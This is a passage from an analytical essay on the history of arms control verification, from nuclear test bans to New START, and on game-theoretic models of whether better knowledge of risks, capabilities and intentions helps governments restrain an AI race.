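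This method of cheating, called decoupling, could work but was probably much harder than opponents of a ban implied. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. When the United States tried to prepare a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, it budgeted $3.2 million and a year's work. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity. Even so, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, opponents in Congress and the executive branch treated the new findings as conclusive proof that nobody could verify a full ban.

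### Three inspections or seven

The United States responded to these doubts with a research program called Vela. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government spent roughly that much.

Vela soon affected the negotiations. In 1961, the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than 100, and that only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unexplained. In August 1962, American and British delegates said they would ask for fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 they had previously proposed. After the Cuban Missile Crisis that October, the United States lowered its request to between eight and ten.

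According to Daley, by early 1963 one side wanted seven inspections and the other three. Richards and Zavales say those figures were for automatic seismic stations, and that one side wanted eight to ten inspections and the other two to three. In both accounts, better data had helped close most of the gap, but the Cuban missile crisis makes it hard to tell how much of that was due to seismology.

For a rough calculation of how much the remaining difference mattered, suppose that seismologists can't explain 12 events in a year, that one is a secret test, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits give a 25% chance of reaching the test, and seven give 58%. If the cheating country needs three tests and all of them are among the 12 events, the chance of reaching at least one is 62% with three visits and 95% with seven. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious events,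 but they might also reach the right place and find nothing.

Seismology can supply such percentages, but governments have to decide whether 62% is enough. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In Gallagher's account, the measurable limits of instruments and the real costs of evasion narrow the range of reasonable opinion. Within that range, verification is "adequate" when political leaders decide to tolerate the remaining risk. Opponents of an agreement can therefore keep asking for more certainty, and each request will sound like an engineering requirement. Decoupling served opponents well because nobody could rule it out.

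The events of 1963 support Gallagher. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Richards and Zavales conclude that a full test ban would have lacked that support even if Moscow had accepted an American proposal for the number of inspections. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty provided for no inspectors or monitoring network because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

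To win over his generals, Kennedy promised an extensive program of underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

### From Vela to the 1996 treaty

The most useful discovery came slightly too late, in 1963, when seismologists reported a difference between the waves from earthquakes and those from explosions. Both send waves through the Earth's deep interior and along its surface, but most of the earthquakes studied produced surface waves five to ten times as large as those from an explosion with interior waves of similar size. By comparing the two types of wave, an analyst can tell an explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site.

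According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s this method met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although the network would have needed more stations near the Soviet Union. Their paper gives most of the figures below. The yields in the last two rows were calculated with later formulas for the Nevada and Soviet test sites. Those for 1996 are rough because they extend the formulas to very small explosions.

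| Date | Network | Underground explosions it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing stations | 90% identified at 20 kilotons and above |
| 1958 | Penney's proposed posts | 90% identified at 5 kilotons and above |
| 1959 | The same posts, after the new American data | 90% identified at about 20 kilotons and above |
| 1963 | System the United States was considering | Most detected from 1 kiloton in granite, 2–6 in softer rock, 20 in loose sediment |
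| Late 1960s | American-built worldwide network | Identified from magnitude 4.5, or about 5 kilotons in Nevada and 1 at the Soviet site |
| 1996 | Network designed for the full ban | Detected from about magnitude 3.25, or perhaps 0.15 kilotons in Nevada and 0.03 at the Soviet site |

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and did not ratify the treaty. Hard rock at the Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test produced a stronger signal than a Nevada test of the same size. Under later formulas, a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate the same test at roughly 470 kilotons.

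Settling the matter required access to the test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent a team to the other's test site to measure a nuclear explosion with cables buried near the bomb. Such measurements let seismologists check their readings from far away. The two countries ratified the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990. The measuring technique already existed, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government was much more willing than its predecessors to let American scientists use it on Soviet soil.

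Seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries began meeting in 1976 in the Group of Scientific Experts. They planned a global network and ran trial exchanges of data in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Daley treats their two decades of work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. When negotiations on a full test ban opened in January 1994, diplomats had a tested design to work from, and they finished the text in under three years.

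The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 countries on a fixed list have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). CTBTO (2026), the body that runs the monitoring network, counts 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 countries have yet to ratify, including the United States, China and Russia. More than 90% of the network's 337 facilities are running, and they have detected all of North Korea's declared tests. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

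Countries have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996, after more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. The monitoring network probably helps by making a secret test risky, but the major powers had other reasons to stop, including the end of the Cold War. That restraint now looks less secure. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported for the Associated Press that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

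### Counting launchers from space

Satellites are better evidence for the verification argument. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Instead of using inspectors, each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Before satellites, an American government would have needed inspectors on Soviet territory to be confident of such a count, and the Soviet government had consistently resisted them.

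The agreement came about because the two governments had a shared reason to stop building, as well as satellites to check compliance. The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from space since 1960, but the talks grew out of a secret letter that President Johnson sent to the Soviet premier in 1967. In the letter, which Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*, Johnson warned that if both countries built missile defenses and then more missiles to overcome them, they would incur "colossal costs" without making their people much safer.

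The limits also depended on what satellites could photograph. Satellite images showed silos but not the warheads inside them, so the agreement limited launchers without limiting warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile.

### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Perkovich recounts that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose the complete ban in 1981, partly to help win support in Congress for new weapons. Gorbachev surprised Washington by accepting it six years later. The biggest change since 1981 was the Soviet leaders' willingness to admit inspectors.

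Inspectors still needed a way to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had a longer range. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports only that the two missiles had an identical first stage, though some accounts say they looked identical from the outside.

Suppose inspectors visit a base that used to hold SS-20 missiles and now declares only SS-25s. Each missile sits in a closed canister that the hosts will not open. Measuring the canister or the first stage might not show which missile is inside, but an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Plutonium in the warheads gives off neutrons that pass through the canister wall. The inspectors count these neutrons at agreed points along the canister and compare the counts with reference readings. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one, so the inspectors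 can identify the missile without seeing its design.

The detector made the inspections more useful and easier for the hosts to accept, but only after Soviet leaders had let inspectors stand next to the missile.

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. Russia later deployed a missile that the treaty prohibited, and Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the old balance as unfavorable. American intelligence detected the violation, but Russia did not reverse it despite years of accusations, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

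### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons are the hardest case for the claim that technical progress makes arms control easier to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans their development, production and stockpiling, but it did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons program.

Genetic engineering began soon afterward, and over the following decades the skills and equipment for working with dangerous organisms spread to thousands of universities and companies. A country that could quickly grow a large quantity of an agent from a small sample had less need for a stockpile that inspectors might find. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Better instruments for identifying microbes did not solve this problem, because a laboratory may have a legitimate reason to keep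 a dangerous microbe.

Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk. This was a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off. But Daley also lists disputes over export controls as a reason for the failure, so the technology was not the only cause.

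In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments agreed to intrusive inspections of chemical plants, even though a large civilian industry uses the regulated materials every day. This suggests that civilian uses alone do not make inspection impossible. One difference from biological weapons is that an army needs tons of a chemical weapon, while a biological agent can be grown from the contents of a vial.

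### What the Uppsala data show

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to look at the whole record. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University that covers arms control agreements since 1817. Researchers there published the database in June 2024 and extended it a year later. It links four datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they regulate, the ways of verifying compliance, and the connections between agreements.

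In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The lowest level has no oversight and contains nearly 40% of the agreements, more than any other level.

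Independent verification peaked in the 1990s, when governments made 17 new agreements that included it, but they made none in the 2000s. Satellites, sensors and computers improved during that decade, so a shortage of tools can't explain the drop. Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier success to mutual trust at a time when both sides felt highly vulnerable. Another possible explanation is that governments had already made the easiest agreements.

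These counts are useful but rough, partly because they treat a minor regional declaration and a major nuclear treaty as equals. The essay also lists SALT and the INF Treaty as examples of independent inspection, although SALT I relied on each side's own satellites and the INF inspectors worked for the two governments. Some agreements without formal oversight may also be easy for outsiders to check themselves.

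*Trust but Quantify*, by another team at the same event (Wan, Miars and colleagues), scores the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score gives most weight to the number of verification methods and how much inspectors can see.

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
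| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The team thinks political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The Antarctic Treaty scored low even though it lets its main parties send observers anywhere in Antarctica at any time, which is a reason to be cautious about the scoring method.

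Despite strong verification, three of the four highest-scoring agreements have since ended, and the United States withdrew from the Iran deal.

### Why New START lapsed

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had mature monitoring methods. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes without limits*, the two countries exchanged data and notified each other of changes, and each made up to 18 inspection visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. His stated reason, paNOW reported, was that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine.

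Even without inspectors, the US State Department had "high confidence" that Russia did not breach New START on a large scale in 2024, although Russia may have briefly gone slightly over the warhead limit (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*). The US could therefore still detect a large violation through national intelligence, but that was not enough to save the treaty.

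Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump at first called this a good idea. Hours after the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, he rejected the offer and called for a new treaty, DW reported. The next day, an American official told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. The objection was that China had no limits, and better inspections of Russia could not change that.

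In late September, the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

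### The order of causes

Monitoring shaped the content of arms control agreements more than their timing, which depended mainly on politics. It influenced which nuclear tests the 1963 treaty covered and why SALT I counted launchers. But governments banned biological weapons with no means of checking compliance, and they left underground nuclear testing unlimited for years after seismologists could monitor it. These cases complicate the conclusion of Help Net Security's article on military AI that the technical work has to come first because no agreement can stand until verification works.

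CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion after examining a wider range of weapons. It lists the ability to verify among the things that make an agreement feasible, along with clear rules, the ability to comply and a small number of necessary parties. Whether states want an agreement depends above all on how useful they think the weapon is.

Arms control efforts and technical work can also come before political change. Perkovich argues that political relations and arms control reinforce each other, so pursuing restraint can improve relations. Vela's data led Washington to ask for fewer inspections, and the Group of Scientific Experts gave diplomats a design they could use once their governments were ready. Preparing tools early can shorten the delay between a political opening and a treaty, which matters because such openings may be brief. The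 one that produced the agreements of the 1990s lasted little more than a decade.

These conclusions rest on a few cases, most of which involve the same two countries. A single clear case of good monitoring without an agreement is enough to show that good monitoring is not sufficient. But so few cases are much weaker evidence of how often better monitoring decides whether countries reach an agreement.

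### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some Cold War agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could win. A secret test, or even a few dozen hidden missiles, would not have let one superpower disarm the other. Daley points out that AI may not offer the same reason for restraint if a lead could become a lasting monopoly. Governments would then have reason to demand more certainty about compliance than they ever did with nuclear tests.

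Governments also built and owned the missiles they were negotiating over. AI is more like biology or chemistry in this respect, because private companies lead its development. A government that signs an AI agreement must therefore also make its companies comply and protect their secrets from inspectors.

AI negotiators also have less time. The seismologists took two decades to develop their network, but Daley thinks an AI equivalent would have to work in short cycles, revising its methods as it went.

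Every improvement in seismologists' instruments was a lasting gain, because a one-kiloton explosion in a given type of rock shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1958. AI inspectors could not count on lasting gains, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Biological inspectors would have faced a similar problem as equipment became smaller and more common.

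## How understanding a rival's position changes the incentive to cooperate

If AI inspectors can't count on lasting gains from their instruments, an agreement has to rely more on how much the parties want to keep it, which depends partly on what they believe. A government can learn how dangerous advanced AI is to everyone, how far ahead or behind its rival is, and what its rival wants. It may know a lot about one of these and little about the others, and each kind of knowledge can make an agreement more or less likely.

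### How much confidence restraint requires

Suppose two governments each decide whether to race or hold back. Both believe that any race has a chance q of ending in a disaster, which would be worth 0 to each of them. The invented payoffs below show what a government can expect from each choice.

| | If the other side holds back | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1(1 − q) |
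| Race | 10(1 − q) | 4(1 − q) |

If q is 0.2, a government does better by racing whatever the other side does. It can expect 8 instead of 6 if the other side holds back, and 3.2 instead of 0.8 if the other side races. Both therefore race and get 3.2 each instead of the 6 they would get from mutual restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

If q is 0.5, racing alone is worth only 5, less than the 6 each government gets when both hold back. Each government therefore prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races (2 against 0.5). Game theorists call this an assurance problem, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The preference for racing alone over mutual restraint disappears at q = 0.4, where 10(1 − q) equals 6.

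A government in an assurance problem has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. If it puts that chance at p, it can expect 6p + (1 − q)(1 − p) from restraint and 10(1 − q)p + 4(1 − q)(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is at least as good if

p ≥ 3(1 − q) / [6 − 7(1 − q)].

| Believed chance that a race ends in disaster | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the other side will hold back |
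|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | No level is enough |
| 40% | 6 | 100% |
| 50% | 5 | 60% |
| 60% | 4 | 38% |
| 70% | 3 | 23% |
| 90% | 1 | 6% |

The more dangerous a race looks, the less assurance a government needs from verification. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is holding back, and an inspection that honest parties always pass finds nothing wrong. If q is 0.5, that estimate has to rise to 60% to justify cooperation, which requires an inspection that would catch a racing rival 83% of the time. If q is 0.7, the estimate has to rise only to 23%, and a 17% chance of catching a racing rival is enough. An inspection that catches half of all violations is therefore too weak in the first case and more than good enough in the second.

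### When both sides learn about the danger

A government can see the danger and still race because its rival does not see it. If A puts q at 0.7 but B puts it at 0.2, B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it expects a payoff of 1.2 from racing and 0.3 from holding back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a more general condition for the switch. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military value. The first to build it gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of winning, where x is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A −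 B), before subtracting c. The countries face an assurance problem if c is larger than this gain, and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise.

If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, for example, the gain is 1.8. Raising B to 8 reduces the gain to 0.6, so a smaller danger would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. The way the parties share the gains can therefore partly replace fear as a reason for restraint.

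Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favor acceleration until governments have common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows about them, knows that the other knows, and so on. A joint test, or an accident that both sides investigate together, might provide this, but private briefings in two capitals would not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

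News about when AGI will arrive can weaken or strengthen the incentive to hold back. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the danger by 0.8, but holding back yields 0.1 more than racing alone in every round before AGI arrives. The countries then keep holding back only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 11%, so a forecast that AGI is close would end their restraint. If the danger exceeds the gain, the same forecast makes restraint more attractive.

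The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple rule for how likely disaster must be before building nothing becomes the better choice. If winning with a safe system is worth W, a disaster is worth −D and building nothing is worth 0, the threshold probability is q = W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

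The rule is correct, but much depends on the value chosen for W. One commenter on the essay observed that a leader who expected superintelligence to extend their own life might value winning very highly. The heads of AI companies also would not be the ones signing a treaty.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, argues that governments alarmed enough to take safety seriously will also realize that lasting economic and military dominance is at stake. In the payoff example, suppose that a government starts with q at 0.3 and values a safe victory at 10, so that racing alone is worth 7. After studying AI more closely, it raises q to 0.6 and the value of a safe victory to 20. Racing alone is now worth 8, so the government is more tempted to race even though it thinks a race is twice as dangerous as it did before.

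This is a serious problem for the understanding argument, because evidence that a system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. A system that can break into foreign networks on its own is frightening partly because it would be useful to whoever controlled it. Evidence that developers can't control their systems should encourage cooperation more, since it raises q without making victory look better.

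### When each side learns who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build AI and finds that knowing a rival's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

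A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
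| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At enmity 1, a team with a lead of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10% risk of disaster, while a team with a lead of 0.1 runs a 90% risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the second column, where there is less enmity and a lower μ means that cutting corners matters more relative to skill.

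The safest case in the table is complete ignorance, but governments could hardly arrange that, since they know something about their own laboratories. The model also measures how carelessly teams race and includes no way for them to agree to stop. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so hiding capabilities could make a race safer but an agreement less likely.

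*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance when m is 6 and more than 99% when m is 60. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, states gain little by cutting corners on safety, and those that discover a wide gap between themselves and their rivals compete less.

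Emery-Xu and colleagues' result makes the earlier finding a special case, but that case may be the one that applies to AI. They expect decisiveness to be high when states are confident about how to build a technology and expect fast progress, and both conditions increasingly hold for AI.

Cold War races illustrate the model. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate count would have weakened the case for hurrying, but even after learning that it was far ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

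The atomic bomb project also shows that fear of a rival can start a program that officials, budgets and new purposes then keep going. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed.

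*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way a known gap can cause trouble. In its model, states either pause or race toward superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it. The harm from losing control, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Suppose C is 2.5, the loser gets nothing, and states are fairly sure how to build the system. If neither state is ahead, the paper's formulas give an assurance problem, in which both would pause if they could trust each other.

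Now suppose both learn that one of them is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add to the danger. The laggard prefers to race, because racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. The laggard's incentive to race fits the main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

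In Armstrong and colleagues' model, states choose how carefully to race, and news of a wide gap makes the race safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose whether to race at all, and the same news breaks a pause. A negotiator would therefore have to know which choice the other government was making before deciding whether to reveal their own government's position.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly polls, open letters, summits and new safety institutes, none of which required a government to give up a lead. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before there is agreement that it is safe.

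### When each side learns what the other wants

In the payoff example, a government that holds back while its rival wins safely gets 1, which is a guess about how the winner would behave. With q at 0.5, a government needs 60% confidence to hold back. If it learned that the winner would share the benefits, raising the payoff from losing to 3, it would need only 33%. If it learned that the winner would dominate it so completely that losing was as bad as a disaster, it would need 67%.

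A rival's aims also affect how much its relative position matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the general result, a wider gap lowers the risk if hostility is low and raises it if hostility is high. A government that learned only the size of the gap therefore could not tell which effect to expect.

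In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study what happens when each side is unsure whether the other would ever stop. They model two companies but think the model may also apply to countries. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too.

In the model, each company improves its technology until it stops for good, and each step forward by the leader risks a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. Suppose another month of work would raise a company's profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster. The company keeps going even if its rival has stopped. If the work would raise profits by only 1%, the company wants to stop, provided its rival does too. When each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, one can stop first and count on the other to follow.

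Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company thinks the other might be "crazy", meaning that it would never stop. They define trust as each company's confidence that its rival is rational. In a setting where both would like to stop immediately if the other did, the outcome depends on that confidence:

- If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes.
- If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects.
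- If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster monitoring can make cooperation harder. When trust is moderate, a company that expects to hear quickly when its rival stops has a reason to keep going and let the rival stop first. This can prevent both from stopping early, although even faster monitoring makes that possible again. Governments that improved detection a little without improving trust could therefore make restraint less likely for a while.

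A government's aims are also harder to check than its chips. A government that intends to dominate has good reason to claim it is only defending itself, and a new leader may abandon a promise that a predecessor made sincerely. Better evidence comes from actions that a government with aggressive aims would be reluctant to take, such as admitting inspectors or giving up a project it could have finished.

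### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to cooperate. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for an American race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

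Rivals would have a strong reason to attack American data centers before the United States finished the project. To avoid an attack, the United States would need rivals that did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so the United States would not need to beat them. A project of that size would be hard to hide. Rivals that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety.

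The advantage would also have to come from very fast progress, since other countries could keep up with slow progress or interrupt it. But fast progress gives researchers little time to learn how to control what they are building. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overpower their own country's courts and elected government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. Their table fits a trust dilemma only if the second number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, and they consider political will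 the bigger obstacle.

The argument is strong against someone who accepts both assumptions, but many people reject at least one. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would be decisive. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power, because it could not test a disarming strike in advance and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, states have much less military reason to race, but the trap argument is also much weaker. Officials who see AI mainly as an economic contest would find little in the argument to change their minds.

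Others may think superintelligence would be decisive but controllable. Katzke and Futerman argue that their assumptions make a loss of control more likely, but take no position on how likely it is. A government that trusted its engineers could accept this argument and still judge the risk worth taking.

In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. If it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%, it would hold back. Its decision depends as much on what it knows about China as on what it knows about AI.

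Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial work, although both can run on the same clusters. They concede that training spread across many sites or more efficient algorithms would make control harder.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect mutual understanding to produce a standoff. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies with cyber weapons, and finally bomb data centers. They think this already describes the position of the great powers, because AI projects are easy to damage and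 hard to protect.

Katzke and Futerman predict much the same attacks, but treat them as a reason to agree not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack keeps the peace. They would strengthen this deterrent by making clear in advance how each side would escalate and by keeping large data centers away from cities.

The threat of sabotage could work even if neither side feared losing control of AI. In the payoff example with q at 0.2, racing alone is worth 8 and mutual restraint is worth 6. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability r and leaves the racer with 3 when it does. Racing alone is then worth 8 − 5r, which is less than 6 when r is above 0.4. In that case, a government would hold back even if it did not trust its rival and had signed no agreement.

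But this kind of deterrence requires a lot of knowledge about the rival's project. A saboteur has to find the project before it is finished, which is difficult if the work is spread across many sites, and judge how close it is to success. A wrong judgment either allows the breakthrough or starts an unnecessary conflict. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state might attack a project that posed no real threat. Mueller adds that the victim of a cyberattack or covert sabotage may not know whom to punish.

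Sarah Kreps considers this uncertainty the main danger of the years before AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable because states would spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety. They disagree over whether competitors under pressure would be open with each other, and most of the incentives in the race models suggest they would not.

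Deterrence and agreement affect each other. An agreement needs a penalty for cheating, and the prospect of sabotage could be one. Inspectors could also show that a suspicious data center was harmless, which would remove a reason to attack it. However, a government that expected sabotage would be less willing to tell its rival where its chips were.

### What the superpowers learned from the Cold War

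Joseph Nye examined how the superpowers' ideas about nuclear weapons changed in *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987). He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it sees that its aims conflict and changes its priorities. In Nye's account, both governments learned much about the destructive power of nuclear weapons and the difficulty of controlling them, but they agreed much less about what made an arms race stable.

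The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union is an example of simple learning. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. It also badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link.

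Shared fear after the Cuban Missile Crisis quickly led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate, but only on a minimal measure. They set up a hotline, which cost little, needed no inspectors and limited nobody's weapons. The crisis also taught Soviet leaders that weakness was dangerous. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov warned an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force over the following years.

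Missile defense is a better test of complex learning. In June 1967, President Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. They repeated the warning in Johnson's secret letter that missile defenses would only lead both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin rejected this. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin considered defense moral and attack immoral, and could not see why anyone would want to limit defense.

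Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, accepting a limit that its premier had called immoral. The treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country.

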